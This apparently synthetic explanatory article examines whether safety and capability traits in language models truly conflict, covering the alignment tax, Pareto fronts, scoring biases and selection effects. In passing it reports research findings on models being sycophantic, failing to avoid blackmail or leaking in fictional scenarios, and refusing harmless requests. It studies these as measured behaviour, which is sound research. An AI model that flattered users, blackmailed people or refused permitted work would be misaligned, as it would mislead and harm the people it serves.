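# How to tell whether two desired traits of an AI model truly conflict or only appear to because of how it was trained

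## What it means for two traits to conflict

A trait is a property of a model's behaviour that people want and can score, such as accuracy, harmlessness, warmth or brevity. Developers often find that training a language model towards one trait lowers its score on another. Sometimes the two traits truly conflict, meaning that no model could have done better on both. In other cases, training the model differently would have avoided the loss. A single pair of scores from before and after training can't distinguish these cases.

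Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) reported an unusually large loss in *Safety Tax*. They trained s1.1-32B, a reasoning model (one that writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers), on 1,000 harmful requests, each paired with a short stock thought and a flat refusal. The share of harmful test questions to which the model gave harmful answers fell from 60.4% to 0.8%, but its accuracy on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, also fell from 91.6% to 48.8%. Researchers call such a loss a safety tax, or more broadly an alignment tax. A developer with these results must either accept the loss or pay to search for a better training recipe, which would waste money if the conflict is real. If it isn't, accepting the loss gives up about 43 percentage points of accuracy unnecessarily.

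### Dominance and the Pareto front

The same team measured three models related to that refusal-trained model: the ordinary chat model from which s1.1-32B was derived, s1.1-32B itself, and a version safety-trained on SafeChain, a dataset whose examples contain long reasoning. GPQA is a test of graduate-level science questions.

| Model | MATH500 (%) | GPQA (%) | Harmful answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
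| s1.1-32B after refusal training | 48.80 | 35.35 | 0.80 |
| Qwen-32B-instruct (the original chat model) | 65.20 | 40.40 | 16.70 |
| s1.1-32B after SafeChain training | 87.40 | 51.52 | 30.80 |
| s1.1-32B | 91.60 | 58.59 | 60.40 |

One model dominates another if it scores at least as well on both traits and better on at least one. No model in the table dominates any other, since accuracy and harm both increase with each row down. A line through these four points is not necessarily the limit of what is possible.

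That limit is called the Pareto front. It is the edge of the attainable set, which contains every pair of trait scores that some model could reach, given what the investigator holds fixed. On the front, one trait can rise only if the other falls. In *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022) call a model Pareto optimal if no other model dominates it, and the front is the collection of all such models. Four trained models are four points in the attainable set, and there may be none on the front.

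Huang and colleagues also gave the refusal training to DeepSeek32B, another reasoning model built on the same chat model. It scored 40.40 on GPQA, the same as Qwen-32B-instruct, but gave harmful answers 6.3% of the time rather than 16.7%. It therefore dominates Qwen-32B-instruct, the second row of the table, on those two measures. Qwen-32B-instruct had looked like part of the front only because nobody had yet plotted this fifth model. SafeChain training made a third reasoning model, LIMO32B, worse on both measures, so there was no trade-off. Its GPQA score fell from 49.49 to 41.41, and its rate of harmful answers rose from 29.5% to 30.5%.

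A front can also shrink to one point, when a single model is best on both traits and there is no trade-off between them. One pair of objectives in the experiments in *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) comes close to this. A method meant to produce a range of compromises gave nearly identical responses whatever the weighting, and even training a separate model for each weighting produced only a slight spread.

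### Intrinsic relative to what?

Whether a conflict is "intrinsic" always depends on what the investigator holds fixed. Suppose A(F) is the attainable set under a list of restrictions F, such as "this dataset, this training method, this model size". Removing a restriction keeps every model that was already available and may add new ones, so A(F) either grows or stays the same, and the front either moves outward or stays where it is. A conflict may therefore disappear when restrictions are removed.

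Two traits conflict intrinsically if, for a given task and given measures, the conflict remains however the developer changes the data, training method and model size. If changing one or more of these removes it, the apparent conflict is a training artifact. The definition fixes the task and measures because changing them changes the question. For example, Xin and colleagues studied models that learned to translate English into both French and Romanian. On the training examples, there was a clear trade-off between the two languages. The same models showed no trade-off on new test sentences, where a mixture of roughly 30 to 70 gave the best results for both languages.

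### The training terms

We need to define some terms before discussing the causes. Lambert (2025) explains most of them more fully in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

In pretraining, the first and usually the largest stage, the model learns to predict the next word fragment in an enormous body of text. The resulting model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Supervised fine-tuning applies the same kind of prediction to a much smaller set of prompts with good responses, which teaches the model to behave like an assistant. The refusal training in the opening case was supervised fine-tuning.

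Preference optimization trains a model on comparisons between responses instead of example answers to copy. People, or another AI system, look at two responses to a prompt and mark the better one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a second network, called the reward model, learns to predict these judgements by giving each response a score. The language model then generates responses, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. This can produce odd text that scores well, so developers subtract a KL penalty, which discourages the model from moving away from the reference model (the model as it was before this training). Training maximises the average reward minus β times the KL divergence, where β sets the strength of the penalty. The divergence between distributions P and Q is the sum of P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x)) over all responses x. It is zero when the two models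 give every response the same probability. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on the pairs without a reward model. It raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, and also uses the reference model to limit how far the trained model moves.

All of these methods can update every weight or only a few. Low-rank adapters (LoRA) freeze the original weight matrix W and learn a small correction to it, W + (α/r)BA, where B and A are thin matrices, r is their rank and α is a scaling constant. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, which has almost 17 million entries, a rank-1 correction has 8,192 trainable numbers.

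The random seed is the number that fixes the chance elements of a training run, such as the order of the examples. Two runs that differ only in their seed end with slightly different scores, so a small gap between two recipes may be due to chance. Repeating runs with new seeds does not account for every source of variation. When Xin and colleagues simulated a coarse search over learning rates (the size of each training step), the choice of search grid changed the results six to seven times as much as the seed did.

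### Where an apparent conflict can come from

An apparent conflict between two traits can come from six sources: the scores, the selection of models, the data, the training method, the size of the model, and the task. They are worth checking in that order because a faulty score can make every later experiment unreliable.

Tsoi and Dönmez (2026), in *Which Objectives Need a Dial?*, trained models for helpfulness and one other trait (honesty, truthfulness or instruction-following) on a dataset that GPT-4 had graded. Every model scored below its reference model on the second trait, but the models had also begun to write long, repetitive replies of up to about 970 words. When Tsoi and Dönmez regenerated the replies with repetition blocked, both scores rose by 0.10 to 0.15. By comparison, training on a pair of traits that did improve together had gained about 0.07 or 0.08 on the same scorer. They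 leave open whether the scorer was biased against repetition or the new replies were really better. Either way, much of the apparent conflict between helpfulness and honesty came from how the models generated their text.

Selecting which models to release can make two independent traits appear to conflict. Suppose a laboratory trains 100 models, of which half are safe and, independently, half are skilled at mathematics. Then 25 have both traits, 25 are only safe, 25 are only skilled, and 25 have neither. If the laboratory discards the last group and releases the rest, half of the skilled models it releases are safe, while all of the unskilled ones are. Anyone who studies only the released models will find that the skilled ones are less likely to be safe.

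Safety examples usually come from another model or from human writers, so their style can differ from that of the model being trained. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that rewriting refusal examples to fit the target model's own way of writing gave 30.2% better average reasoning accuracy than ordinary fine-tuning on the originals, while maintaining safety. The loss in reasoning accuracy also grew as the data moved further from the model's own way of writing.

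In *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025) kept the refusal data but changed the training method, replacing full fine-tuning with low-rank adapters. They tested this on three reasoning models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. The adapters made the models about as safe as full fine-tuning did and preserved most of their reasoning ability. Their explanation is that refusal needs only a small change to the weights, while full fine-tuning changes the weights in many directions unrelated to refusal.

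Two skills may compete for capacity in a small model. Xin and colleagues made a translation model two, three and four times as deep, and each deeper model had a strictly better Pareto front than the original, with gains in both French and Chinese. Each model still had a front, however, so extra capacity recovered part of the loss but did not remove the trade-off between the languages.

Some conflicts come from the task itself, because no single answer can satisfy both traits. For example, one sentence can't properly answer a question that needs three paragraphs. In human-graded data, Tsoi and Dönmez found that helpfulness and concision favoured different responses in 77% of the pairs they could compare. Their trained models were concise at one end of the weighting between the two traits and helpful at the other. However, with a shorter limit on the length of training examples, one weighting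 improved both traits. Average scores for both traits can rise even when some prompts force a choice between them.

Refusing a request for a weapon does not stop a model from solving an integral, because the two are separate prompts. If a model's mathematical ability collapses after safety training, there is therefore some reason to suspect the training recipe rather than a true conflict between the traits. There is less reason to suspect it in the case of a chemistry question that a student and a poisoner might type in the same words, because the model receives the same prompt from both and has to choose one response.

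### Why one success outweighs many failures

A claim that a conflict is intrinsic covers every possible training recipe, including those nobody has tried, so one counterexample refutes it. If somebody trains a model that dominates a point on the supposed front, that point was not on the actual front.

*SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) offers a counterexample of this kind, although it calls the trade-off between safety and reasoning "fundamental" when reviewing earlier methods. Its recipe mixes safety and reasoning data and removes from each safety update the component that would directly undo reasoning. For a 14-billion-parameter model, average safety rose to 94.28 from a reported 65.80 (the eight scores behind that starting figure average 60.80), which is a very large gain from either starting point. Average ability rose from 73.35 to 73.84, but without one extra problem solved in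 a thirty-problem mathematics contest it would have fallen to 73.17. The 7-billion-parameter model lost a little ability, going from 65.50 to 64.82. A cautious reading is that the recipe greatly improved safety with roughly no loss of ability, which is enough to refute the idea that large losses are unavoidable. The new model may still have a front of its own. Another recipe might reach the same safety with better mathematics, or further gains in one trait might start to reduce the other.

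Failing to train both traits into a model is much weaker evidence than succeeding. Huang and colleagues concluded that there "seems to be an unavoidable trade-off", but they limited this claim to a pipeline that trains reasoning first and safety second. They tested two safety datasets on three models of the same size, always with full fine-tuning. Testing ten more datasets with the same method would have provided little evidence about low-rank adapters, which Xue and Mirzasoleiman tried later that year. Failed attempts are some evidence of a conflict, and stronger evidence when they differ widely from one another and capable people have tuned them well, but a better training method could still exist. Only a proof can rule out every method, and only under the proof's assumptions.

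Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) similarly conclude in *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, that the evidence on the alignment tax is a reason to measure safety and usefulness together, but does not justify assuming that usefulness must suffer.

It is also a mistake to conclude that two traits don't conflict at all because a better training recipe reduced the tradeoff between them. Suppose safety training lowers accuracy by 30 points, and a new recipe achieves equal safety with a loss of only 5. Then 25 points of the loss were an artifact of the first recipe, but the experiment doesn't show whether any recipe could remove the other 5. With Xue and Mirzasoleiman's adapters, the 14-billion-parameter model still did slightly worse on programming and the 8-billion-parameter model did slightly worse on a mathematics contest, while the 7-billion-parameter model improved. Drops that small could also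 be noise.

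## Checking that scoring or model selection did not create the conflict

Faulty scores or a misleading choice of models can make two traits appear to conflict. These are the first two causes to rule out, since most of the checks need no new training.

### Predicting conflicts from the data

Tsoi and Dönmez wanted to predict before training which traits would conflict. They tested seven pairs, each combining helpfulness with one other trait. Four pairs came from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people scored responses to 10,459 prompts, and three from UltraFeedback, in which GPT-4 scored responses to 63,967 prompts. For verbosity, they trained for both longer and shorter responses, which made eight settings in total.

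The preference-pair conflict rate is the share of response pairs in the data where the response that scores higher on one trait scores lower on the other. It counts only pairs that answer the same prompt and have no tie on either trait. HelpSteer has 21,184 such pairs for helpfulness and correctness, and the two traits conflicted in about 570 of them, a rate of 2.7%. Reversing the direction of a trait turns a rate of c into 1 − c, so the 77% rate for concision means a rate of about 23% for verbosity.

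Their other measurement is the correlation between the two traits' scores across the reference model's answers to 400 test prompts. The reference model was trained by supervised fine-tuning on the more helpful responses. ArmoRM, a reward model that scores traits separately, scored each answer on both traits. The correlation ranges from −1 (one score falls in a straight line as the other rises) to 1 (they rise together in a straight line). A high correlation does not guarantee a low conflict rate, because the correlation is calculated across answers to different prompts. An easy prompt can raise both scores even if the traits would favour different answers to it.

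The training method was a version of DPO with a weight w between 0 and 1. For each pair of responses, let d be how much more strongly the trained model favours the more helpful response than the reference model does, measured in log-probabilities. Let m be how much higher a separate reward model scores that response on the second trait. Training minimises −log σ(z), where σ is the logistic function and z = (βd − (1 − w)m)/w. When the more helpful response is also better on the second trait, m lowers z, so the model must favour that response more strongly to reach the same loss. A negative m weakens the push towards the helpful response. Training favours helpfulness when w is near 1 and the second trait when w is near 0.

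| Trait paired with helpfulness | Graded by | Correlation | Conflict rate | Weights at which both traits improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | People | 0.981 | 0.027 | All |
| Coherence | People | 0.911 | 0.067 | All |
| Complexity | People | 0.095 | 0.202 | Two of five |
| Verbosity | People | −0.162 | 0.226 | Only 0.9 |
| Concision | People | 0.162 | 0.774 | None |
| Honesty | GPT-4 | 0.854 | 0.181 | None |
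| Instruction-following | GPT-4 | 0.879 | 0.164 | None |
| Truthfulness | GPT-4 | 0.810 | 0.192 | None |

The two measurements predicted the results well on HelpSteer. With a weight of 0.1, for example, correctness rose from 0.636 to 0.706 and helpfulness from 0.621 to 0.702. They did not predict the results on UltraFeedback, where no weight improved both traits in any of the three pairs, even though all three had high correlations and fairly low conflict rates.

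In the UltraFeedback scores, when the second trait was honesty or instruction-following, average helpfulness also fell, at every weight. In a trade-off, one trait should gain while the other loses. If both fall, something has more likely damaged both scores, and the obvious candidate here was the long, repetitive text the models had started to write.

When Tsoi and Dönmez blocked repetition, both UltraFeedback scores rose but average HelpSteer scores moved by less than 0.01, although the text changed about as much on both datasets. Replies became 59% shorter on average on UltraFeedback and 49% shorter on HelpSteer, and the share of replies that repeated a run of four tokens fell by more than 60 percentage points on both.

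A fair comparison also needs the reference model's replies regenerated in the same way. When this was done, the models trained for honesty or instruction-following beat the reference on both traits at every weight. Honesty, for example, rose from 0.535 to between 0.548 and 0.553, and helpfulness from 0.442 to at least 0.544. Truthfulness still fell in the models trained for it, from 0.595 to between 0.543 and 0.574, while helpfulness rose by about 0.1. Concision also still conflicted with helpfulness. Changing only how the models generated text therefore removed the conflict in two of the four settings where no weight had improved both traits.

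The study is limited because each result comes from one random seed and a 7-billion-parameter model released in 2023, and because the only scorer, ArmoRM, was trained on data that includes both datasets. The study suggests that GPT-4's grades may track length more closely than people's grades do. However, the HelpSteer and UltraFeedback runs also used different base models and numbers of training steps, so the source of the grades may not explain the whole difference.

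### Checking the scores

The first thing to check is answer length. *Play Favorites* (2025) reports that language models acting as judges gave longer answers higher scores, both overall and on every separate quality. If the scorer for one trait rewards length and the scorer for the other penalises it, a model that only writes longer answers will appear to have improved on one trait and worsened on the other. If both scorers reward length, longer answers can make two conflicting traits look compatible.

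A statistical adjustment can also control for length, without regenerating replies. Arena-Hard, a test in which a judge compares pairs of replies, has a length-controlled version. It models the probability that model A beats model B as σ(a − b + kL), where a and b are the models' strengths, L is the difference in length on a standard scale, and k is how much the judge favours length. The fitted a − b compares the models at equal length. In *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (2026), this adjustment lowered the score of the paper's own training method on hard prompts from 20.40 to 17.30. The method still beat two rival ways of controlling length (16.93 and 14.07), but was only slightly ahead of training on quality alone (16.60).

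Longer answers are sometimes better, so removing the effect of length can also remove some real quality. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites an experiment by Bu and colleagues in which two methods of making reward models less sensitive to length lowered their overall accuracy. The failure rate more than doubled on prompts where people preferred the longer response. It is therefore best to report scores both with and without a length adjustment.

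A second scorer helps if it makes different mistakes from the first. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four small models on harmless data and then asked them 1,840 unsafe questions. Llama Guard rated whether each reply was harmful, and another scorer rated whether it complied with the request. As training of the 1-billion-parameter Llama model continued, harmfulness often fell while compliance rose. Both scores could be right, since a model can respond to a dangerous question with safe information. But an investigator with only the compliance score would conclude that training had made the model less safe.

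The choice of test questions also affected the result. After training on school mathematics, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model gave far fewer harmful answers than the original model to one set of unsafe questions, but more to another.

The same team found a case in which loss of ability looked like loss of safety. Training the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on multiple-choice science questions raised its accuracy from 78.15% to 86.89%, while the rate of harmful replies rose from 27.01% to 48.74%. But models trained on this dataset often answered the safety questions with a single letter too, and Llama Guard marked many of these meaningless replies as unsafe. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend always measuring perplexity alongside safety. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text, and very high values suggest that replies may be incoherent. Reading fifty of the replies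 would also have revealed the problem.

When a model already has the lowest or highest possible score for one trait, the test can hide further changes in that trait while changes in the other remain visible. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested 22 models in *Safety, or Just Capability?* with a role-play prompt meant to get them to answer forbidden requests, and 11 refused every request. If a developer trained one of those 11 to be safer still, this test would show no gain, but other tests could show any loss of helpfulness, so the training would seem only to have made the model less helpful. When scores were averaged over three such prompts, no model had a perfect score.

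Another useful check is to calculate the score a model would get by doing the same thing every time. Wang and colleagues did this for R-Judge, in which models label records of AI agents' actions as safe or unsafe. Its main score is F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of "unsafe" labels that are correct) and recall (the share of unsafe records the model catches). If a fraction π of the records are unsafe, a model that always answers "unsafe" has precision π and recall 1, so its F1 is 2π/(1 + π). With π = 0.527, that is 0.690, which is higher than five of the 21 real models scored. Training that only made a model more suspicious could therefore raise its safety score, but it would also make the model less helpful.

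Counting refusals in both scores causes a similar problem. Suppose a test defines harmlessness as the share of risky prompts a model refuses, and helpfulness as the share of the same prompts it answers. By definition, the two shares add up to 100%, so their correlation is exactly −1 across any set of models.

Real tests are rarely so crude, but they can still count a useful answer as a refusal. *SafeSearch* (2025) describes a reply that declined one part of a request and offered safe ways to achieve a similar visual effect. The scorer for OR-Bench, a test of excessive refusal, marked it as a refusal. Developers can reduce this problem by also measuring helpfulness on ordinary requests, and by judging what a reply contains instead of whether the model refused. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) applied the same idea to training. In its controlled comparison, models trained to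 give the most helpful safe answer matched refusal-trained models on safety, and human reviewers found them considerably more useful.

### Selecting models can create a conflict

Even when the scores are accurate, the choice of which models to include can make two independent traits look negatively correlated. In the earlier example of 100 models, discarding those with neither trait left three equal groups: safe only, skilled only, and both. Each trait is now present in 2/3 of the remaining models, so 4/9 of them would have both if the traits were still independent, but only 1/3 do. The covariance is 1/3 − 4/9 = −1/9 and the variance of each trait is 2/3 × 1/3 = 2/9, so the correlation is −0.5.

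More generally, if two independent traits are each present with probability p and models with neither trait are discarded, the correlation between the traits among released models is −(1 − p). For example, if each trait is present in one model in ten, the correlation is −0.9.

This is Berkson's paradox. *Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning* (2025) defines it as a false association that appears when an analyst conditions on a collider, a variable that two independent variables both affect. Here the collider is the decision to release the model. *Bell Correlations and Selection Bias* (2026) argues that "collider bias" is too narrow a name, because fixing a quantity that depends on two others logically or arithmetically, rather than causally, can also create a correlation between them.

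Keeping only non-dominated models makes the two traits appear to conflict by arithmetic alone. If model A in the non-dominated set is more helpful than model B, then B must be more harmless, because otherwise A would dominate B and B would not be in the set. This holds for every pair, so harmlessness falls as helpfulness rises, and the rank correlation is exactly −1. The same would happen if the two scores were random and independent, in which case about five of 100 models would be non-dominated on average.

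Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *EvoPref*, reported a correlation of −0.67 between helpfulness and harmlessness and took it as confirmation that the two sometimes conflict. Their algorithm evolves a population of 32 low-rank adapters for a 7-billion-parameter model over 50 generations. It makes random changes to the adapters and preferentially selects non-dominated ones as parents of the next generation. A separate archive divides the possible scores for helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty into 1,000 cells. Each cell holds one adapter, which is replaced only if a new adapter in that cell dominates it. The correlation comes from the final archives, which contained 187 adapters on average.

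The archive is only partly a non-dominated set, because an adapter can stay in it even if an adapter in a different cell dominates it. An adapter that is weak on both helpfulness and harmlessness can also stay if it scores well on honesty. The rules therefore do not force a correlation of −1. But most adapters that reach the archive descend from parents chosen for being non-dominated, so they are not a representative sample of possible adapters, and some of the −0.67 correlation may come from that selection.

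The scoring could also have contributed to the correlation. Guo and colleagues scored helpfulness with a reward model and harmlessness with Llama Guard on the same batch of 256 prompts, and a refusal could raise the harmlessness score while lowering the helpfulness score. The correlation is therefore weak evidence of an intrinsic conflict. Their experiments also included a random search, and the correlation among its adapters would be more informative because the search did not select parents.

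A conflict can also appear by chance when only a few models are compared. Wang and colleagues compared how well models recognised harmless agent records with how little of a harmful task they completed. Among the first seven models the rank correlation was −0.64, which the team initially read as a trade-off. With 18 models it was +0.02. When they drew random groups of seven from the 18, a quarter of the groups had a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction, about the rate expected if the two rankings were unrelated. The 18-model result was also fragile, since leaving out one developer's models could move it as low as −0.22 or as high as +0.39.

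### General capability can hide a conflict

Comparisons across models can also hide a real conflict. If larger, better-trained models score higher on everything, two traits will rise together across models even when improving one harms the other at any given level of ability.

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) measured how closely safety test results follow general ability. They standardised the results of 12 ability tests and combined them into a single capability score, weighting the tests to capture as much of the variation between models as possible. This score accounted for 70.8% of the variation among 26 chat models. Its rank correlation was 0.82 with ETHICS, a test of moral knowledge, and 0.81 with TruthfulQA, which asks questions that invite common misconceptions. For comparison, the mathematics sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance tests,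 correlate at about 0.815. The capability score's correlation with resistance to sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) was −0.67, so more capable chat models tended to be more sycophantic.

A partial correlation estimates how two traits relate at equal capability. If the traits have a correlation of r with each other, and of s and t with capability, the partial correlation is (r − st)/√((1 − s²)(1 − t²)). Suppose each trait has a correlation of 0.8 with capability, and the two traits have a correlation of 0.5 with each other. The partial correlation is then (0.5 − 0.64)/0.36, or about −0.39. The traits rise together across all models, but among equally capable models, those that score higher on one trait tend to score lower on the other.

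In newer results, the link with capability varies between safety tests. *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures how readily models behave unsafely in agent tasks, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and a model's rating on LMArena, a leaderboard based on users' votes. Wang and colleagues found that models with more knowledge completed more customer-service tasks (a rank correlation of 0.60). More knowledgeable models in the same set were less likely to avoid blackmail or leaking in fictional scenarios (−0.44), though the correlation weakened to −0.16 when the team enlarged the set to 40 models. An investigator therefore has to measure the effect of capability separately for each test.

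Adjusting for the wrong variable can bring back Berkson's paradox. Users' votes probably reward both accuracy and a pleasant manner. Among models with equal ratings, a less accurate model must make up for it some other way, perhaps by being more pleasant. Adjusting for the rating could therefore make the two traits appear to conflict. Adjusting for scores on a knowledge test is safer, although Wang and colleagues warn that their test leaves out skills such as planning and using tools.

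### A correlation that changes sign

Amin (2026), in *Lying Is Just a Phase*, reported one of the strongest apparent conflicts. Across eight models in the Pythia family, which ranges from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, scores on TruthfulQA had a correlation of −0.989 with scores on HellaSwag, which Amin uses as a measure of reasoning. In a permutation test, randomly reshuffling the scores produced so strong a correlation with a probability of 4 in 100,000.

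That rules out chance, but it doesn't show that reasoning harms truthfulness. The eight models differ in size, and any score that rises steadily with size will have a strong negative correlation with any score that falls steadily. TruthfulQA scores might fall with size for a reason unrelated to reasoning. A tiny model may not have learned the misconceptions that the questions invite, and could do better by guessing. The correlation also depends heavily on which models are compared. Ren and colleagues, whose capability score included HellaSwag, found a correlation of +0.70 between capability and TruthfulQA in a varied set of 27 base models (models without chat training). Amin also found positive correlations among larger models from several families, and concluded that the conflict disappears above a size that varies by family.

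Amin also argued that narrow models create the conflict because their final layer has too little room to express both abilities. As part of his evidence, he divided every score by the model's width, which is the length of the vectors it passes from layer to layer. The Pythia correlation then changed from −0.989 to +0.963. The correlation also became positive in all four other families he tested, going from −0.981 to +0.995 in BLOOM, for example.

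Dividing the scores by model width could produce this reversal through arithmetic alone. Suppose three models score 30, 45 and 60 on reasoning and 45, 40 and 35 on truthfulness, which gives a correlation of exactly −1. Suppose also that their widths are 1, 4 and 10 times the smallest model's width. After division, the reasoning scores are 30, 11.25 and 6, and the truthfulness scores are 45, 10 and 3.5. Both sets of scores now fall steeply, and their correlation is +0.998. The models haven't changed, and dividing by any other number that grew as fast would have had the same effect.

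Logarithms show why. If x and y are the scores and v is the width, the covariance of log(x/v) and log(y/v) is

cov(log x, log y) − cov(log x, log v) − cov(log y, log v) + var(log v).

The final term is always positive. Test scores are limited to 0–100% and often change by a factor of two or less across a model family, while width may grow tenfold. The final term can then outweigh the rest and make the covariance positive whatever the relationship between the traits. Amin concedes that dividing both measures by the same growing quantity can create a false positive correlation, and offers other evidence that doesn't use ratios.

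For that evidence, Amin compared the internal vectors that a model produces for reasoning prompts with those it produces for truthfulness prompts. In the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, their similarity fell from 0.725 before the final layer to 0.639 after it, and a wider final layer raised it to 0.805. This comparison avoids the problem with division, and the result is consistent with a bottleneck. However, vector similarity doesn't measure whether answers are correct, and the final layer increased similarity in the 410-million and 2.8-billion-parameter models. A more direct test would train models of different widths with the same parameter count and data, then compare their undivided scores on both tests.

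## Measuring what alignment training costs

Once the scores are reliable, an investigator can measure the alignment tax. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, used the term in a 2019 talk and credited the idea to the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, according to Wiktionary's *alignment tax* entry. LessWrong's *Alignment Tax* page defines it broadly to include extra developer time and computing power as well as lower performance. Experiments on language models usually measure only the lower performance.

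Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) made an early measurement in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*. They placed 14 sample conversations with a polite, helpful and accurate assistant before each test question, and compared the scores with and without them. On two tests of writing Python code, the conversations lowered the scores of smaller models but raised those of models with 13 and 52 billion parameters. On Lambada, which asks for the last word of a passage, they lowered scores slightly at every size. But changing the format of the Lambada questions moved the scores by much more than the conversations did. A measured alignment tax therefore means little unless both models answer the same questions in the same format.

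### The formula and what it leaves open

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, write the standard formula as

tax = Φ(reference model) − Φ(aligned model),

where Φ is the score on a fixed set of tests. A positive tax is a loss of ability and a negative tax is a gain. The formula does not specify which reference model to use, which abilities to test, how safe the aligned model has to become, or how far it may move from the reference.

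The formula measures losses against the pretrained model, but Sun and colleagues' experiments measure them against models already trained to follow instructions. The choice of baseline can change the result a great deal. In the opening case, s1.1-32B scored 42.8 points lower on MATH500 after refusal training than before, but only 16.4 points lower than the older chat model it was built from.

The choice of which abilities to test matters just as much. When Sun and colleagues gave the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 chat model supervised safety training, its score did not fall on GPQA and fell 1.5 points on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. It fell 7.0 points on IFEval, which checks whether a model follows precise instructions, and 8.1 points on AdvGLUE, which tests language understanding on deliberately altered text. An average of these drops mostly reflects which tests the investigator included.

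Averages of percentage changes are especially easy to distort, because a small change from a low starting score counts as a large percentage. Sun and colleagues summarise four safety tests and six ability tests by the average percentage change from the original model. Ordinary safety training scored 33.91 and their own method scored 39.06. Without SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, ordinary training would lead by 46.2 to 42.5. The original model answered only 3.33% of the SimpleQA questions correctly. Ordinary training reduced this to 0.79%, which counts as a 76% loss, while their method raised it to 3.61%.

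Two models can also have the same alignment tax even if training changed one much more than the other. The KL divergence between each model and the reference model measures this change, but only on the prompts used to compute it, so a model that hardly changes on safety prompts may still change a lot on translation prompts.

### Comparing methods at the same level of safety

A training method can always reduce its tax by changing the model less. Leaving the model unchanged has a tax of zero but makes it no safer. We can therefore compare the taxes of two methods only where both reach the same level of safety.

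Sun and colleagues' results for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 chat model show how much this matters. StrongReject measures how well a model resists harmful requests, and higher scores here mean a safer model. The last row gives results for a model made by blending the original weights with the weights after supervised fine-tuning.

| Model | StrongReject | IFEval | Tax on IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
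| Original | 56.59 | 67.28 | – |
| DPO with low-rank adapters | 87.35 | 58.99 | 8.29 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 97.27 | 57.12 | 10.16 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, blended with the original | 77.34 | 63.96 | 3.32 |

DPO with adapters had a lower tax than supervised fine-tuning (8.29 points against 10.16), but supervised fine-tuning also made the model considerably safer. The DPO model's safety score is almost exactly halfway between those of the full and blended supervised models. If the tax rises linearly with safety between those two, supervised fine-tuning would have a tax of about 6.8 points at the DPO model's level of safety, which is lower than DPO's.

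The straight line is an assumption, which a developer could check by testing more blends until one matched the DPO model's safety score. That blend would still match the DPO model only on StrongReject. The same straight-line estimate puts supervised fine-tuning slightly behind DPO on WildChat, another safety test (about 41 against 44), and far ahead on a test of stereotypes (about 91 against 72). It is therefore best to match models on the kind of safety that matters for the intended use and to report the other safety scores as well.

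### InstructGPT and pretraining text

InstructGPT, a set of models that OpenAI trained to follow instructions, provided one of the first signs that part of the tax comes from the training recipe. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied supervised fine-tuning and then RLHF to GPT-3 models with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters. People strongly preferred the new models' answers, but scores fell on several older tests, including SQuADv2 (questions about a passage, some of which the passage doesn't answer), DROP (questions that require counting or arithmetic on a passage), HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) and translation from French to English.

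The team mixed ordinary pretraining text into the reinforcement learning stage to recover these abilities. This added γ times the average log-probability of the pretraining text to the usual RLHF objective. They set γ to 27.8 and used eight pretraining examples for every reinforcement learning example, which doubled the training time. The table gives the results for the largest model, with and without worked examples in the prompt.

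| Test | Worked examples in prompt | GPT-3 | RLHF | RLHF with pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 | No | 64.30 | 43.68 | 59.85 |
| SQuADv2 | Yes | 69.75 | 51.95 | 69.93 |
| DROP | No | 27.53 | 13.08 | 15.23 |
| DROP | Yes | 35.27 | 27.78 | 33.34 |
| HellaSwag | No | 78.1 | 74.3 | 80.7 |
| HellaSwag | Yes | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| French to English | No | 38.92 | 24.16 | 34.28 |
| French to English | Yes | 39.93 | 26.58 | 36.76 |

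With worked examples in the prompt, the model no longer scored below GPT-3 on SQuADv2 and scored above it on HellaSwag, but it was still 1.9 points behind on DROP and 3.2 behind on translation. Without worked examples, it regained only about 2 of the 14 points it had lost on DROP. A separate model with only supervised fine-tuning scored 15.79 on that test, which suggests that most of the loss came from the supervised stage rather than from reinforcement learning.

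Ouyang and colleagues also tried to keep the 1.3-billion-parameter model closer to its starting point by raising the KL penalty to 100 times its usual strength. This still did not restore the lost scores, and it sharply reduced the reward. That is probably because the penalty applied to answers to customers' prompts, so it did little to directly limit changes in how the model handled reading tests or translation.

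After the recovery, people liked the answers about as much as before, but the share of TruthfulQA answers that were both true and informative fell from 75.2% to 68.9% in the largest model and from 52.4% to 28.5% in the smallest. The experiment shows that plain RLHF reduced reading and translation ability more than was necessary to reach the same human preference ratings, but not that a model can keep those abilities without becoming less truthful.

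Mixing in other kinds of data can also fail. When Sun and colleagues added 10,000 general instruction examples to supervised safety training of the Qwen model, it scored 70.38 for safety on StrongReject, compared with 90.48 when trained on safety data alone, and 53.42 for instruction following on IFEval, compared with 57.30.

### Comparing the cost across languages

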